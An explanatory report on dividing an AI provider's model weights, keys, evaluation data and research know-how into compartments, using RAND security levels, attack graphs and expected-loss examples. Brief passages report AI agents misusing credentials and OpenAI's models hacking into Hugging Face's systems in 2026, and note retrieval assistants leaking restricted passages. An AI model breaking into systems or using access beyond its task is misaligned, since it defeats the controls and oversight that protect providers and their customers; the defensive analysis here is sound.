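# Compartmentalising an AI provider's model weights, keys and evaluation data to limit what a breach exposes

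## What an AI provider has to protect, and what a compartment does

Compartmentalisation divides an organisation's secrets, and the systems and people that handle them, into groups with separate access. An AI provider, a company that trains AI models and sells the use of them, has to protect the models, the keys and passwords to its systems, the tests that measure what its models can do, and the research know-how behind the models. Sooner or later somebody will steal an account, break into a server or bribe an employee, and compartments limit how much that person can take.

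Suppose a thief has the working login of one engineer at each of two providers, and both engineers maintain the software that runs tests on new models.

At the first provider, all technical staff have roughly the same access. The thief opens the shared storage and finds finished models, test questions with their answers, and configuration files containing plain-text passwords for other services. The thief also learns from the chat history how the company is training its next model. The test questions take minutes to copy. The models take much longer, but nothing stops the copying, and the passwords let the thief return after the company locks the engineer's account.

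At the second provider, the same login gives access to the test software, one set of questions without the answers, and a service that accepts prompts and returns a model's replies. The engineer could never read the model files, so the thief can't either. The account holds only one password for another system, which works only for the test service and expires that evening. The theft still matters, because anyone who has the questions can train a model on them. The thief may also be able to do more than copy data. On Borg, one of Google's internal infrastructure systems, members of a "production role" can read, write or delete the data that the role owns and run code with its authority, according to Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services*. Anyone who steals a member's account gets the same powers.

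The second provider has put the engineer in a *compartment*, which is a set of secrets, systems and people whose access the company keeps separate from the rest. The *blast radius* of an account, machine, key or person is everything an attacker can reach after compromising it. A speaker at Conf42 (2021), an online conference for software engineers, compared limiting the blast radius to dividing a ship's interior so that one hole does not sink it.

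Two rules limit how much a breach exposes. *Least privilege* means giving each person or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. A backup program that only has to copy files breaks this rule if it can also delete them. Google applies the rule to its own network, where plugging a laptop into a conference-room socket gives no more access than connecting from anywhere else on the internet. *Need-to-know* means sharing information only with people whose work requires it, whatever their rank or general clearance. A chief executive who wants to browse the answer key to a biology test probably doesn't meet that requirement.

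Compartments come from government secrecy. In June 1940 the US government's Committee on Uranium became part of the new National Defense Research Committee. The new committee's security rules followed those of the Army and Navy and required "strict compartmentalization of information", according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. The Army later extended the policy to nearly every activity of the atomic bomb programme. Workers could have only the classified information their jobs required. Managers broke up plant blueprints before distributing them and split orders for raw materials among suppliers. Many scientists hated the policy. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that it had delayed the project by eighteen months, and Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, sought a compromise between free exchange and the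 Army's policy in a June 1943 memo, as the historian Alex Wellerstein notes in *Documents from Restricted Data*.

### The assets

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever holds them can run or modify the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concentrated on weights because they embody the expensive computing, data and research that went into the model. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids these costs and pays only for the computing to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) at 2024 prices. The thief also needs the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force on protecting models from states, pointed out in a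 talk called *Security* that thieves can remove the safety training and that the provider can no longer control who uses the stolen model.

*Keys and credentials* are the secrets that unlock data or prove identity. They include the encryption keys for stored weights, the tokens that programs use to call one another, and employees' passwords. They are an obvious first target because, although they are valuable only for the access they give, they give access to everything else. RAND sorted 38 ways to steal weights into nine categories, one of which consists entirely of ways to compromise existing credentials. These are tricking staff, cracking passwords, finding credentials left exposed, and using a small foothold to gain wider access.

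*Evaluation data* is the material a provider uses to test its models. If leaked test questions get into a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability, and leaked answer keys make this worse. Some tests contain hazardous material, such as expert-written questions about handling pathogens, that could itself help somebody do harm. From unreleased results, a thief could learn what a coming model can do and where its safeguards failed.

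*Algorithmic insights* are the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes methods for training models, improving them after training and running them efficiently. It reports that between 2012 and 2023 such progress halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A thief who steals weights has one working model at once, while a thief who steals an insight needs enough chips, data and engineers to use it but can then apply it to every later model. Weights can also reveal some of the techniques that produced them, so a provider that loses its weights may also lose some of its research, even if its research notes are secure.

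### Dividing, revoking and copying

How well compartments protect each asset depends on whether the asset is still useful in pieces, whether the provider can cancel it after a theft, and how many copies must exist.

| Asset | Useful when divided? | Revocable after theft? | Copies that must exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No, a model needs all of them to run | No | At least one wherever the model runs |
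| Keys and credentials | Yes, by system, task and lifetime | Yes, by replacement | Few, and each can be short-lived |
| Evaluation data | Yes, by subject, and questions apart from answers | No, though the provider can write new tests | Few, for the test's authors and the scoring system |
| Algorithmic insights | Partly, since researchers often need to combine them | No, though they go out of date | Many, including those in people's heads |

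Providers routinely spread a large model over many chips, so no single chip holds all of it. But the chips have to work together to produce an answer, and an attacker who controls the system that coordinates them can usually get the whole model. A provider can put different models in different compartments, but it can't split one model between two teams and expect either to use its half.

The damage from a stolen key is fairly easy to limit, because a company can issue a separate key for each service, let it expire within hours, and cancel it at the first sign of trouble. But cancelling a key only stops future use. If the thief has already copied an encrypted file and the key that opens it, the thief can still open that copy after the provider puts a new key on its own.

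A provider can't cancel leaked weights the way it can cancel a key. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press accounts of leaks from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. If evaluation data leaks, the provider can restore the test by writing new questions, but this takes experts' time, makes scores harder to compare with old ones, and can't make hazardous material secret again. Insights lose their value as rivals find the same thing or something better, which can take weeks or years.

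The number of copies matters because each is another place to steal from. RAND considered five environments in which providers need to protect weights:

- model training
- research on trained models, such as fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose)
- internal deployment, for the company's own use
- a public API, the interface through which outside customers send requests
- on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model itself

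A commercially successful model may well be in four or five of these environments at once. They differ a good deal in who can interact with the model. A training cluster might serve a few dozen engineers, a public API takes requests from anyone with an account, and an on-premises copy runs under another organisation's control. RAND warned that a provider can secure its systems thoroughly and still lose the weights through one extra, less secure copy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues dropped the division by environment for insights, because the same technique may exist as code, in a design document and in an engineer's memory.

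The size of model weights partly makes up for their disadvantages. The largest models take up terabytes, which RAND expected to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. An answer key, by contrast, is small enough to email. Participants in a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that some of the most valuable insights could be passed on in a conversation at a party.

### Attackers and security levels

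A provider has to decide whom it is defending against, because a boundary that stops an amateur may do little against an intelligence service. Much of the field now uses a scale from RAND's 2024 report to make this decision. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs against the capacity with the same number.

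| Attacker capacity | Comparable operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: can likely thwart these attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: can likely thwart most of them |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | SL3: can likely thwart them |
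| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4: can likely thwart most of them |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most of them |

The wording is deliberately weakest for SL5. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 are best read as a compromise between these judgements.

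The third row matters most for compartments. RAND left insiders out of the SL2 threat model while calling them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. An insider and an outsider with a stolen login both start with a legitimate account. A defence that only checks who is logging in does little to stop them, and the damage depends on what the account can reach. In May 2025 Thiergart informally guessed that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some well behind, but that guess is now well over a year old.

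RAND published two follow-ups in the summer of 2026. The first, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (20 July), adds a set of insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, parallel to the SL scale. Neither scale is designed for evaluation data, so a provider that wants a level for its tests has to adapt one. The second, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (4 August), sets out a design for SL5 buildings that run finished models, with strict internal partitions and hardware links that carry data in only one direction. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable, but it now holds that providers can build these centres with proven technology. That claim covers only a design with fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access, which would not suit a research group that changes its code every day. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot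 projects.

### Less damage, not fewer break-ins

Compartments do not stop an intruder from getting in through a convincing phishing email or an unpatched server, and RAND stressed that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. They also do not stop people from giving away what they are permitted to know. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, learned a substantial part of the bomb's technical secrets there and passed them to the Soviet Union from June 1945. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant at the laboratory, helped a second group of spies. The National Counterintelligence Center records that the bomb project's agents discovered the spying at Los Alamos only in late summer 1945, after the war had ended. It also records that project leaders found no German espionage, but it is hard to know how much compartments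 contributed to that.

Limiting who can read the weights makes them harder to steal. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees and all of them can read the weights, so any stolen employee account gives access. If the company cuts the number to 20, an account stolen at random has a one in a hundred chance of giving access. The real improvement is smaller than a hundredfold because serious attackers will look for those 20 accounts, though 20 accounts are also far easier to guard closely than 2,000. But a thief who gets into one of them and can copy the weights still leaves with the entire model.

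## Deciding where the boundaries go

Cutting the number of accounts that can read the weights from 2,000 to 20 helps only if an intruder can't use one of the other 1,980 to get into one of the 20. An organisation chart won't show whether that is possible. A provider has to map who and what can reach each secret, including by indirect routes, and then decide which connections to remove. The procedure is a loop:

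1. List the assets and every copy of each, including backups and files on laptops.
2. List the people, services and AI agents that touch them.
3. Draw a graph of which accounts, machines and people can control or read which others.
4. From each point on the graph, work out everything an attacker could reach.
5. Remove the links that expose the most for the least use.
6. Redraw the graph and repeat.

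*Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes phases in much the same order: choose what to separate, find what it depends on, set the policies, then deploy them. A 2022 White House memorandum requires federal agencies to isolate their systems so that an intruder in one can't easily move to the next.

AI agents belong on the list because they hold credentials and can use them in ways nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A coding assistant that runs on another company's servers also belongs on the list, because it sends code to that company. From ISL4 upwards, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues bar developers who work with sensitive insights from using such assistants.

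### Drawing the graph

Most companies have some record of which users can access which resources, if only for their auditors. *Rethinking Identity Risk Through Attack Paths*, from Today's General Counsel, calls this an access graph and contrasts it with an attack graph, which shows the steps an intruder can chain together, including steps nobody meant to allow.

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) describes an attack graph built for an organisation with nearly 200,000 machines. Its links run from each account to the groups it belongs to, from each account or group to the machines it administers, and from each machine to every account that logs in to it. The links from machines to accounts are easy to miss. They exist because a machine keeps a token when an administrator logs in, and whoever controls the machine can use that token to act as the administrator elsewhere.

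Computing the reach of an intruder is simple once the graph exists. Chen, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement*, start with a list r of machines, marked 1 if the attacker controls them and 0 if not. They also make a table B, which gives for any two machines the number of users who can log in to both. They then repeat one step until the list stops changing:

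r(next) = min(1, r + B × r)

Each round adds every machine that shares a user with a machine already compromised. This is a worst case because it assumes the attacker gets the account of everyone who is allowed to log in to a compromised machine. Dunagan and colleagues counted only the logins they observed over eight and a half days, which is more realistic for that period but misses an administrator who doesn't log in until the following week.

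A provider can sometimes cut a link without taking access away from anyone. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user called Charlie has an account that works on a printer, and an attacker can get from the printer to a data server. Charlie gets a second account for the printer alone, and the original account loses access to the printer. Someone who steals the original account can then no longer reach the data server through the printer, and the only drawback for Charlie is having to use two logins.

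An invented example shows how shared infrastructure can undermine a separation that looks complete. A provider keeps its weights on a research server and a test's answer key on a test server, and each team can log in only to its own server. An arrow means that whoever controls the item on its left can control or read the one on its right.

```
researcher's account -> research server -> weights
evaluator's account  -> test server     -> answer key
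researcher's account -> build server    -> research server, test server
test server          -> backup account  -> weights, answer key
```

The first two lines show the division the provider thinks it has. But researchers write the scripts that the build server runs, and the build server installs software on both other servers. The test server backs up its files each night through an account that can read everyone's backups, and it stores that account's password. Either team can therefore reach both secrets.

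This comparison of the links assumes that the weights are worth 100 and the answer key is worth 10. It also assumes that each person's account has a 5% chance of compromise in a year and that everything else has a 2% chance. The expected loss from each starting point is its chance of compromise times the value an attacker could reach from it. The last column shows the result if the test server gets a new backup password that can add files but not read them.

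| Starting point | Chance of compromise | Value within reach | Expected loss | Expected loss after the backup fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's account | 5% | 110 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Evaluator's account | 5% | 110 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Research server | 2% | 100 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Test server | 2% | 110 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Build server | 2% | 110 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Backup account | 2% | 110 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Total | | | 19.6 | 12.6 |

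The backup fix saves 7.0. Requiring a colleague's approval before researchers can change the build scripts would save only 0.5, because researchers can reach the weights anyway. The researcher's account is the largest entry in the next round, so the provider should ask whether researchers need to read the weight files or only to send prompts to the model.

*Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (Taipale and Lainio, 2026) uses the same kind of score for systems that issue credentials to one another. The total is never lower than the true expected loss, whether or not the compromises are independent, because it counts a secret once for every starting point that leads to it. The overstatement is small when the probabilities of compromise are small.

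Intruders have used shared accounts of this kind in real attacks. SpecterOps (2025), which sells software for mapping attack paths, describes how the criminal group Storm-0501 took over a victim's own network and then crossed into its Microsoft cloud. The group exploited weaknesses in the accounts that synchronised the two and in the multi-factor login rules.

### Choosing which links to cut

A large organisation has too many links for anyone to judge one by one. Dunagan and colleagues' graph had 4.5 million. Their program, Heat-ray, searched for small sets of links whose removal would most reduce what intruders could reach across the whole organisation. An administrator accepted or rejected each proposal, and Heat-ray used the answers to estimate which other changes would be acceptable.

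Before any changes, an intruder starting from any one of 981 out of 1,000 randomly chosen machines could take over more than 1,000 others. One round of changes reduced that number from 981 to 453, and ten rounds reduced it to 41. Choosing the changes took less than three hours, though making them would have taken longer.

Much of the early improvement came from fixing two kinds of mistake. Some machines gave administrator rights to groups with thousands of members. A few automated scripts logged in to many machines with one powerful account, so an intruder on any of those machines could take over all of them. Such a script can instead create a temporary account on each machine, do its work there and delete the account. Dunagan and colleagues needed fewer than 20 lines of new code to convert one script.

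Rules of thumb did much worse. Removing administrator rights from the groups with the widest combination of members and machines left 503 of the 1,000 starting points dangerous. Allowing the most exposed accounts to log in to only one machine each left 776, and doing both left 240. These figures come from calculations on a graph of one organisation's 2007 records, not from real attacks. The software has changed a good deal since then, but there is no obvious reason why looking at the whole graph would no longer work better.

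A provider without such a tool can still look for the machines and accounts that pose the greatest risk. *The epidemiology of lateral movement* (2019) models a compromise as a contagion to find the machines from which it would spread furthest, and also identifies administrators' accounts that often cross between security tiers.

Choosing boundaries by risk can limit damage more than putting them where systems exchange the least traffic, which is done to reduce delay because every crossing adds a credential check. Taipale and Lainio compared the risk-based approach with one that mainly minimised delay, using recorded traffic from a train-ticket application with 32 services. On a fast local network, the boundaries chosen mainly to minimise delay cut the expected damage by about 12% compared with no division. Those chosen with risk in mind cut it by 31% to 36% and stayed within the same limits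 on delay. They had to invent the risk figures, so the size of the gain is only indicative.

In a comparison of designs in small artificial networks, choosing the boundaries before deciding how credentials pass between services gave a worse result than choosing both together in 195 of 230 cases. The difference was large, around 30% on average, where each service passed credentials to the next in a chain.

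### Kinds of boundary

The graph shows which links are dangerous, but staff also need boundaries they can remember and explain. A provider can draw these by deployment context, team or project, customer, or sensitivity.

Deployment context is a natural boundary for machines and credentials. For instance, an intruder who breaks into the public API should not be able to reach the training cluster from there. This boundary gives the weights less protection, because several contexts may each need a copy of the same model.

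Boundaries by team or project suit research, since managers usually know who is working on what. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give examples, including a boundary between new model architectures and the processing of training data, and another between existing capabilities and future research. They expect organisations to differ and leave the choice to each one. But people move between teams, and one of the problems Dunagan and colleagues looked for was administrators who had changed jobs and kept their old access.

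A boundary by customer separates each customer's data, keys and specially trained models, so a breach at one bank need not expose another bank's records. It can't protect weights that several customers hold, because one careless customer can let them be stolen. OpenAI says in a document on its deployments with partner countries that its security measures scale with the capabilities of its models. This is the right approach for weights, because a small customer's copy is as useful to a thief as a large customer's.

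Sensitivity is a particularly good basis for dividing up evaluation data. Hardly anyone needs the answer key to a test about handling pathogens, while many employees might use an arithmetic test, so strict rules for the pathogen test need not slow down work on the arithmetic one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also suggest tighter boundaries for techniques that are unusually easy to pass on or that stay useful for a long time. But somebody has to decide what counts as sensitive, and cautious people will label too much. Intruders will also know where to look if the most valuable secrets have their own compartment.

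Most providers will need a mix of schemes. A reasonable default is to divide machines and credentials by deployment context, research by project, and anything customers supply by customer, with a few strict compartments for the most dangerous material. Applying every scheme to everything would be a mistake, because five contexts, ten projects and three levels of sensitivity make 150 compartments, most of them nearly empty. Access can also vary within a compartment. Google lists separation by role, location and time as ways to control the blast radius. For example, a credential might work only in one data centre or only until the evening.

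### OpenAI's tents

OpenAI has drawn unusually strict boundaries between projects. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had tightened its control of sensitive information and its vetting of staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Under a policy called "information tenting", employees could work only on projects they were specifically cleared for, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, only people cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space.

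City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* describes how the policy walled off even senior staff from one another, frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the *Financial Times*, as quoted in Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. Both accounts appear to rely on the same newspaper report and its unnamed sources, so their agreement adds little evidence.

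If the remark is accurate, the tents had only one level of access, so OpenAI had to give someone who needed a single result from Strawberry access to the whole project or to none of it. On an access graph, this is one large group with rights to everything in the project, which gives each member a larger blast radius than their work requires. Tents with several levels of access would be safer and less annoying. Maginative adds that OpenAI has since refined the approach, but doesn't say how.

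Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI announced new security protocols in August 2026, after the Hugging Face hack. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, OpenAI also said it had introduced "universal monitoring" of AI agents based on its Astra model, including during training and evaluation. Monitoring agents is different from restricting what staff may know, and it is unclear whether the tents still exist or in what form.

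### Ten compartments

An example with invented numbers shows how much compartmentalising can achieve and how easily a provider can undo it. Suppose a provider has ten entry points, such as ten employees' accounts, and an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each one in a year, independently of the others.

If the provider has divided nothing, an attacker who compromises any one of these ten accounts can reach everything. The chance that none is compromised is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of losing everything is about 40%.

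Now suppose the provider divides its secrets into ten equal and perfectly separate parts, with one entry point each. The attacker still has a 40% chance of breaching at least one part, but each success yields only a tenth of the total. The expected loss is 10 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 5% of the total. The chance of losing everything is 0.05^10, about one in ten trillion.

Real compartments are never this separate. They usually share a *control plane*, the systems that grant access and configure everything else, such as the service that checks logins. If the control plane has a 2% chance of compromise and opens all ten compartments, the expected loss is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or about 6.9%. The expected loss rises by only about two percentage points, but the chance of losing everything rises from one in ten trillion to one in fifty. A monitoring system that can read every compartment creates the same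 problem.

This can happen even when the boundary works perfectly. In an example from Taipale and Lainio, a boundary separates a login service from a payments service and an orders service, which both accept the credentials it issues. An attacker who takes over the login service can reach the other two.

Suppose next that all ten compartments hold a copy of a model's weights, and a thief needs only one. Leaving the control plane aside, the chance that at least one copy gets out is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40% again. Division alone has not reduced the risk, but keeping the weights in only one compartment would reduce it to 5%.

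These results assume that compromises are independent, but ten compartments may well run the same unpatched software or depend on the same supplier. In the extreme case, the only way in is a single flaw that has a 5% chance of being discovered and opens all ten compartments at once. The expected loss is still 5%, but it now comes entirely from a 5% chance of losing everything. An undivided provider would face the same risk, so the boundaries add no protection in this case. A provider should therefore calculate the chance of the worst outcome as well as the expected loss.

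Brass-Gershovich and colleagues respond to this risk at ISL4 by removing shared databases and file systems, and at ISL5 by using different vendors and cloud accounts for the most sensitive compartments. This makes sense when compartments hold different secrets. It can backfire when they hold identical copies of the weights, because ten different systems give a thief ten separate chances. In the extreme case above, where all the copies share one weakness, the chance of theft is 5% rather than 40%.

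When compartments differ in value, a provider should put more effort into guarding the most valuable ones. Suppose one compartment contains 91% of the value and the other nine contain 1% each. If every compartment still has a 5% chance of compromise, the expected loss stays at 5% of the total value. But attackers will concentrate on the most valuable compartment, and if its chance of compromise rises to 20%, the expected loss is nearly 19%. If the provider instead lowers that chance to 1%, the expected loss falls to about 1.4%.

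The values of separate assets can't always be added together. Exposing test questions along with their answers, for example, can do more damage than the total from exposing each separately, so the provider should give the combination its own value and check which starting points would let an attacker reach both.

### When another compartment costs too much

The benefit of each additional boundary shrinks quickly. The next table uses the same ten entry points, each with a 5% chance of compromise, and divides them and the assets equally among different numbers of compartments.

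| Compartments | Entry points in each | Expected loss | Expected loss with a 2% shared control plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40.1% | 41.3% |
| 2 | 5 | 22.6% | 24.2% |
| 5 | 2 | 9.8% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 1 | 5.0% | 6.9% |

With the shared control plane, the first division saves about 17 percentage points. Going from five compartments to ten saves less than five points in total, or about 0.9 per added compartment. If the delay, mistakes and administration from each added compartment cost the provider more than 0.9% of the value of its secrets, it should stop at five.

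Exceptions can also cancel the benefit. Suppose the provider creates one account that opens all ten compartments, for staff who work across them, and that account has the usual 5% chance of compromise. Without the control plane, the expected loss rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.75%. This is the same as the loss from five compartments with no such account, so the provider gains nothing from having ten compartments instead of five.

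Delay is harder to measure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the tension between security and productivity to be worse for insights than for weights, because protecting insights means restricting conversations and documents as well as files. Taipale and Lainio's experiment also can't show when to stop adding domains. The best designs in their reference runs had six domains, but six was the most they tried, and they left out the overhead of managing each domain.

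A provider can use its own access graph to judge roughly whether a boundary is worth keeping. If most members of two compartments already have access to both, and material moves between the two every day, the boundary barely reduces what a breach of any one member's access would expose, and the provider should probably merge the compartments.

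## Passing information between compartments

Teams in separate compartments sometimes need information from each other, usually an answer rather than the files behind it. A provider can handle these requests by *mediated transfer*, passing a reviewed, reduced version of the information across the boundary instead of giving access to the original. Giving access is quicker, but it increases what an attacker could reach by compromising the requester's account.

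Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow one hypothetical request through their insight security levels. A company's training team has a recipe (a combination of techniques and settings) that produces a model of a given ability with much less computing than competitors use. A researcher on another team is deciding what training data to collect next, so she needs to know how well the recipe works with different mixes of data.

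| Level | What the data researcher receives | What a thief of her account obtains |
|---|---|---|
| No compartments | The whole recipe, in a chat channel that dozens of employees can read | The whole recipe, as would a thief of any other account in the channel |
| ISL1: ordinary good security | The whole recipe, from the training team's files | The recipe and every other team's insights |
| ISL2: informal need-to-know | A summary from the head of the training team | The summary and her own team's material |
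| ISL3: named compartments with technical access rules | An authorised summary, through a logged channel | The same, but attempts to collect more may set off an alarm |
| ISL4: separate encryption keys and tracking of derived files | A summary with a unique marker, after two people approve it | The same, but the company can trace the copy if it turns up elsewhere |
| ISL5: separate buildings, staff and suppliers | A reviewed summary that two people carry over by hand | The same, but only from inside her team's building |

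Moving from ISL1 to ISL2 does the most to reduce what the thief obtains, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect it to cost little. At ISL2 and above, the thief always gets a summary and whatever the researcher's own team holds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that at ISL4 even an intruder who controls every server in her compartment learns nothing about the training team's work. This can't be quite right, because one of those servers holds the summary in a form she can read. The higher levels mainly make it harder to get from the summary to the recipe, and they protect against attackers who can do more than steal one account.

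### Enforcing the boundary

At ISL2, the boundary depends largely on managers. The researcher asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who decides that a summary is enough. Other teams can't open the training team's files by default. But no technical control prevents a busy team leader from attaching the whole recipe to the reply, and a thief who sends a convincing request from the researcher's account may get the recipe that way.

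At ISL3, the company writes down what each compartment contains, which systems belong to it and who may enter. Each compartment has a codeword that doesn't reveal its contents. In the example, the training team's is ALPINE and the data team's is SUMMIT. The list that matches codewords to contents is secret. The login system enforces the membership list, so removing someone from the list ends their access on every connected system. Files carry labels that the operating system checks, for instance to stop a program from copying them to a cloud service that the company doesn't manage. Members also sign a separate non-disclosure agreement for each compartment.

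The owner of ALPINE must authorise the researcher's request. Somebody with ALPINE access then writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings, and sends it through a channel that records the transfer. The monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has gone from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. This is a false alarm, and there could be many like it, because ten compartments make 90 possible sender-receiver pairs, each with its own first transfer. A more useful warning sign, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list, is repeated copying from several compartments to one destination.

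ISL4 deals with intruders who have taken over servers rather than a single account. Each compartment encrypts its data with its own keys, so an intruder with administrator rights on SUMMIT's servers can't read ALPINE's files. Before the summary can move from ALPINE to SUMMIT, two ALPINE members must approve the transfer, and a specially secured system re-encrypts the summary for SUMMIT. From then on, the operating system tracks what the researcher does with it. If she copies a paragraph into a planning document, the document inherits the summary's restrictions, and she can't save it to a USB stick without an exemption, which the system logs.

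This kind of tracking spreads restrictions from file to file, so after a few months much of SUMMIT's ordinary work may carry them, and people will routinely ask for exemptions. The system also can't track what someone reads and remembers. The marker shows which copy leaked, but if a thief took that copy from the researcher's account, the evidence will implicate her.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also suggest planting slightly altered training recipes at ISL4 and watching for them outside the company. A provider has to be careful with these, since an employee who trusts an altered setting could waste an expensive training run.

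At ISL5, ALPINE and SUMMIT are in separate shielded buildings and use different suppliers, and nobody belongs to both. The researcher doesn't know who works in ALPINE. She sends her request to an office whose staff may see the details they need to route it, but no technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people take it on removable media to a handover point. Staff wipe the media afterwards. Anyone who moves from one compartment to the other may have to wait out a cooling-off period, and some staff may have to live on site. An attacker who wants both teams' secrets needs a separate operation against each.

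Passing a single answer about data between compartments this way takes a lot of work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that keeping each person in a single compartment is particularly hard in AI research. They also note that a company can choose different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

### What a summary gives away

A good summary starts from the decision the recipient has to make. Suppose the data team can pay for more code, textbooks or web pages. It may be enough to tell them that extra code stops helping once it makes up a third of the data, and that textbooks help more than web pages. They don't need to know how the training team uses the data.

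Several answers that are harmless on their own can together reveal the secret. If the recipe is one of 1,000 plausible combinations of settings, ten yes-or-no answers can be enough to identify it, because each well-chosen answer halves the possibilities and 2^10 is 1,024. The person who approves a transfer therefore needs to see what everyone in the receiving compartment has already received from across the boundary, since colleagues can pool their answers.

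Sharing less information also makes the research harder. The writer of a summary may not know which detail matters, and the recipient can't check it against the original. If the training team changes the recipe, last month's summary may be wrong. The log of transfers then shows who needs a correction.

Sometimes the two teams can combine their secrets without showing them to each other. At ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that build systems combine sensitive components only when a particular job runs, then remove or lock the result. A provider could use the same idea to answer the data researcher's question. She submits a few samples of data, and a system inside ALPINE trains a small model on each and returns only the scores. This gives her measurements instead of somebody's description, but it uses more computing than a summary. The provider still needs to limit the number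 of runs, because many scores together can reveal a secret, just as many answers can.

### How far to trust the levels

The levels rest on expert judgement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with 20 participants, ten in person and ten asynchronously. They also interviewed eight experts for about 45 minutes each. Participants judged whether each kind of attack was feasible and whether defences could mitigate it, and the researchers converted these yes-or-no answers into five-point scores. They then compared the scores for attackers and defences to see where a level was too weak or too strong. They refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about compartments and contains no scores.

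The study didn't test a compartment against an intruder or compare breaches at companies with and without compartments, so it doesn't show how much safer ISL3 is than ISL2. It also leaves open which insights deserve protection.

Participants strongly agreed that protecting insights requires fairly sophisticated compartments, and they largely agreed on what belongs in ISL1 and ISL2. They disagreed about the more expensive measures. Experts from the intelligence community mostly thought precautions such as shielded rooms were essential for defending against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted they were necessary or worth the money.

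Experts on both sides of the dispute about research generally agreed that security was needed and that strong security would be a burden. They disagreed about whether the benefit justified that burden at a particular company.

This panel was not well placed to settle that question, because most of the people judging the burden on research did not do research themselves. It included only one expert in AI research, four in security engineering and four in security leadership. A company considering ISL3 would learn more by trying it with two teams for a few months and recording how many requests cross the boundary, how long each one waits and how often the answer is useless.

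### Assistants that can read everything

The data researcher might well ask an AI assistant before she asks her manager. Many assistants use *retrieval*, in which software searches the company's documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's prompt. If that software uses its own account, which can read every compartment, the researcher may get the recipe just by asking.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase can reveal restricted methods through its suggestions, without anyone intending harm. Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026) raises the same concern about a single system that indexes documents at several classification levels. An assistant on the company's own servers can cross internal boundaries as easily as an outside one, so banning outside assistants, as ISL4 does, doesn't solve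 this problem.

The main remedy is to search with the requester's permissions. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an assistant that answers employees' questions about the company's data. It can query only the tables that the employee may already read. If she lacks access, it tells her or looks for another dataset she can use. It also searches Slack messages and documents in Google Docs and Notion. OpenAI stores these with their permissions, and a retrieval service controls access when a request comes in.

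If the software removes forbidden passages before they reach the model, the model can't reveal them. Giving the model those passages with an instruction to keep them secret is less safe, because a clever question may still draw them out. Saved answers need the same check, because an answer prepared for a member of ALPINE shouldn't go to someone in SUMMIT who asks the same question.

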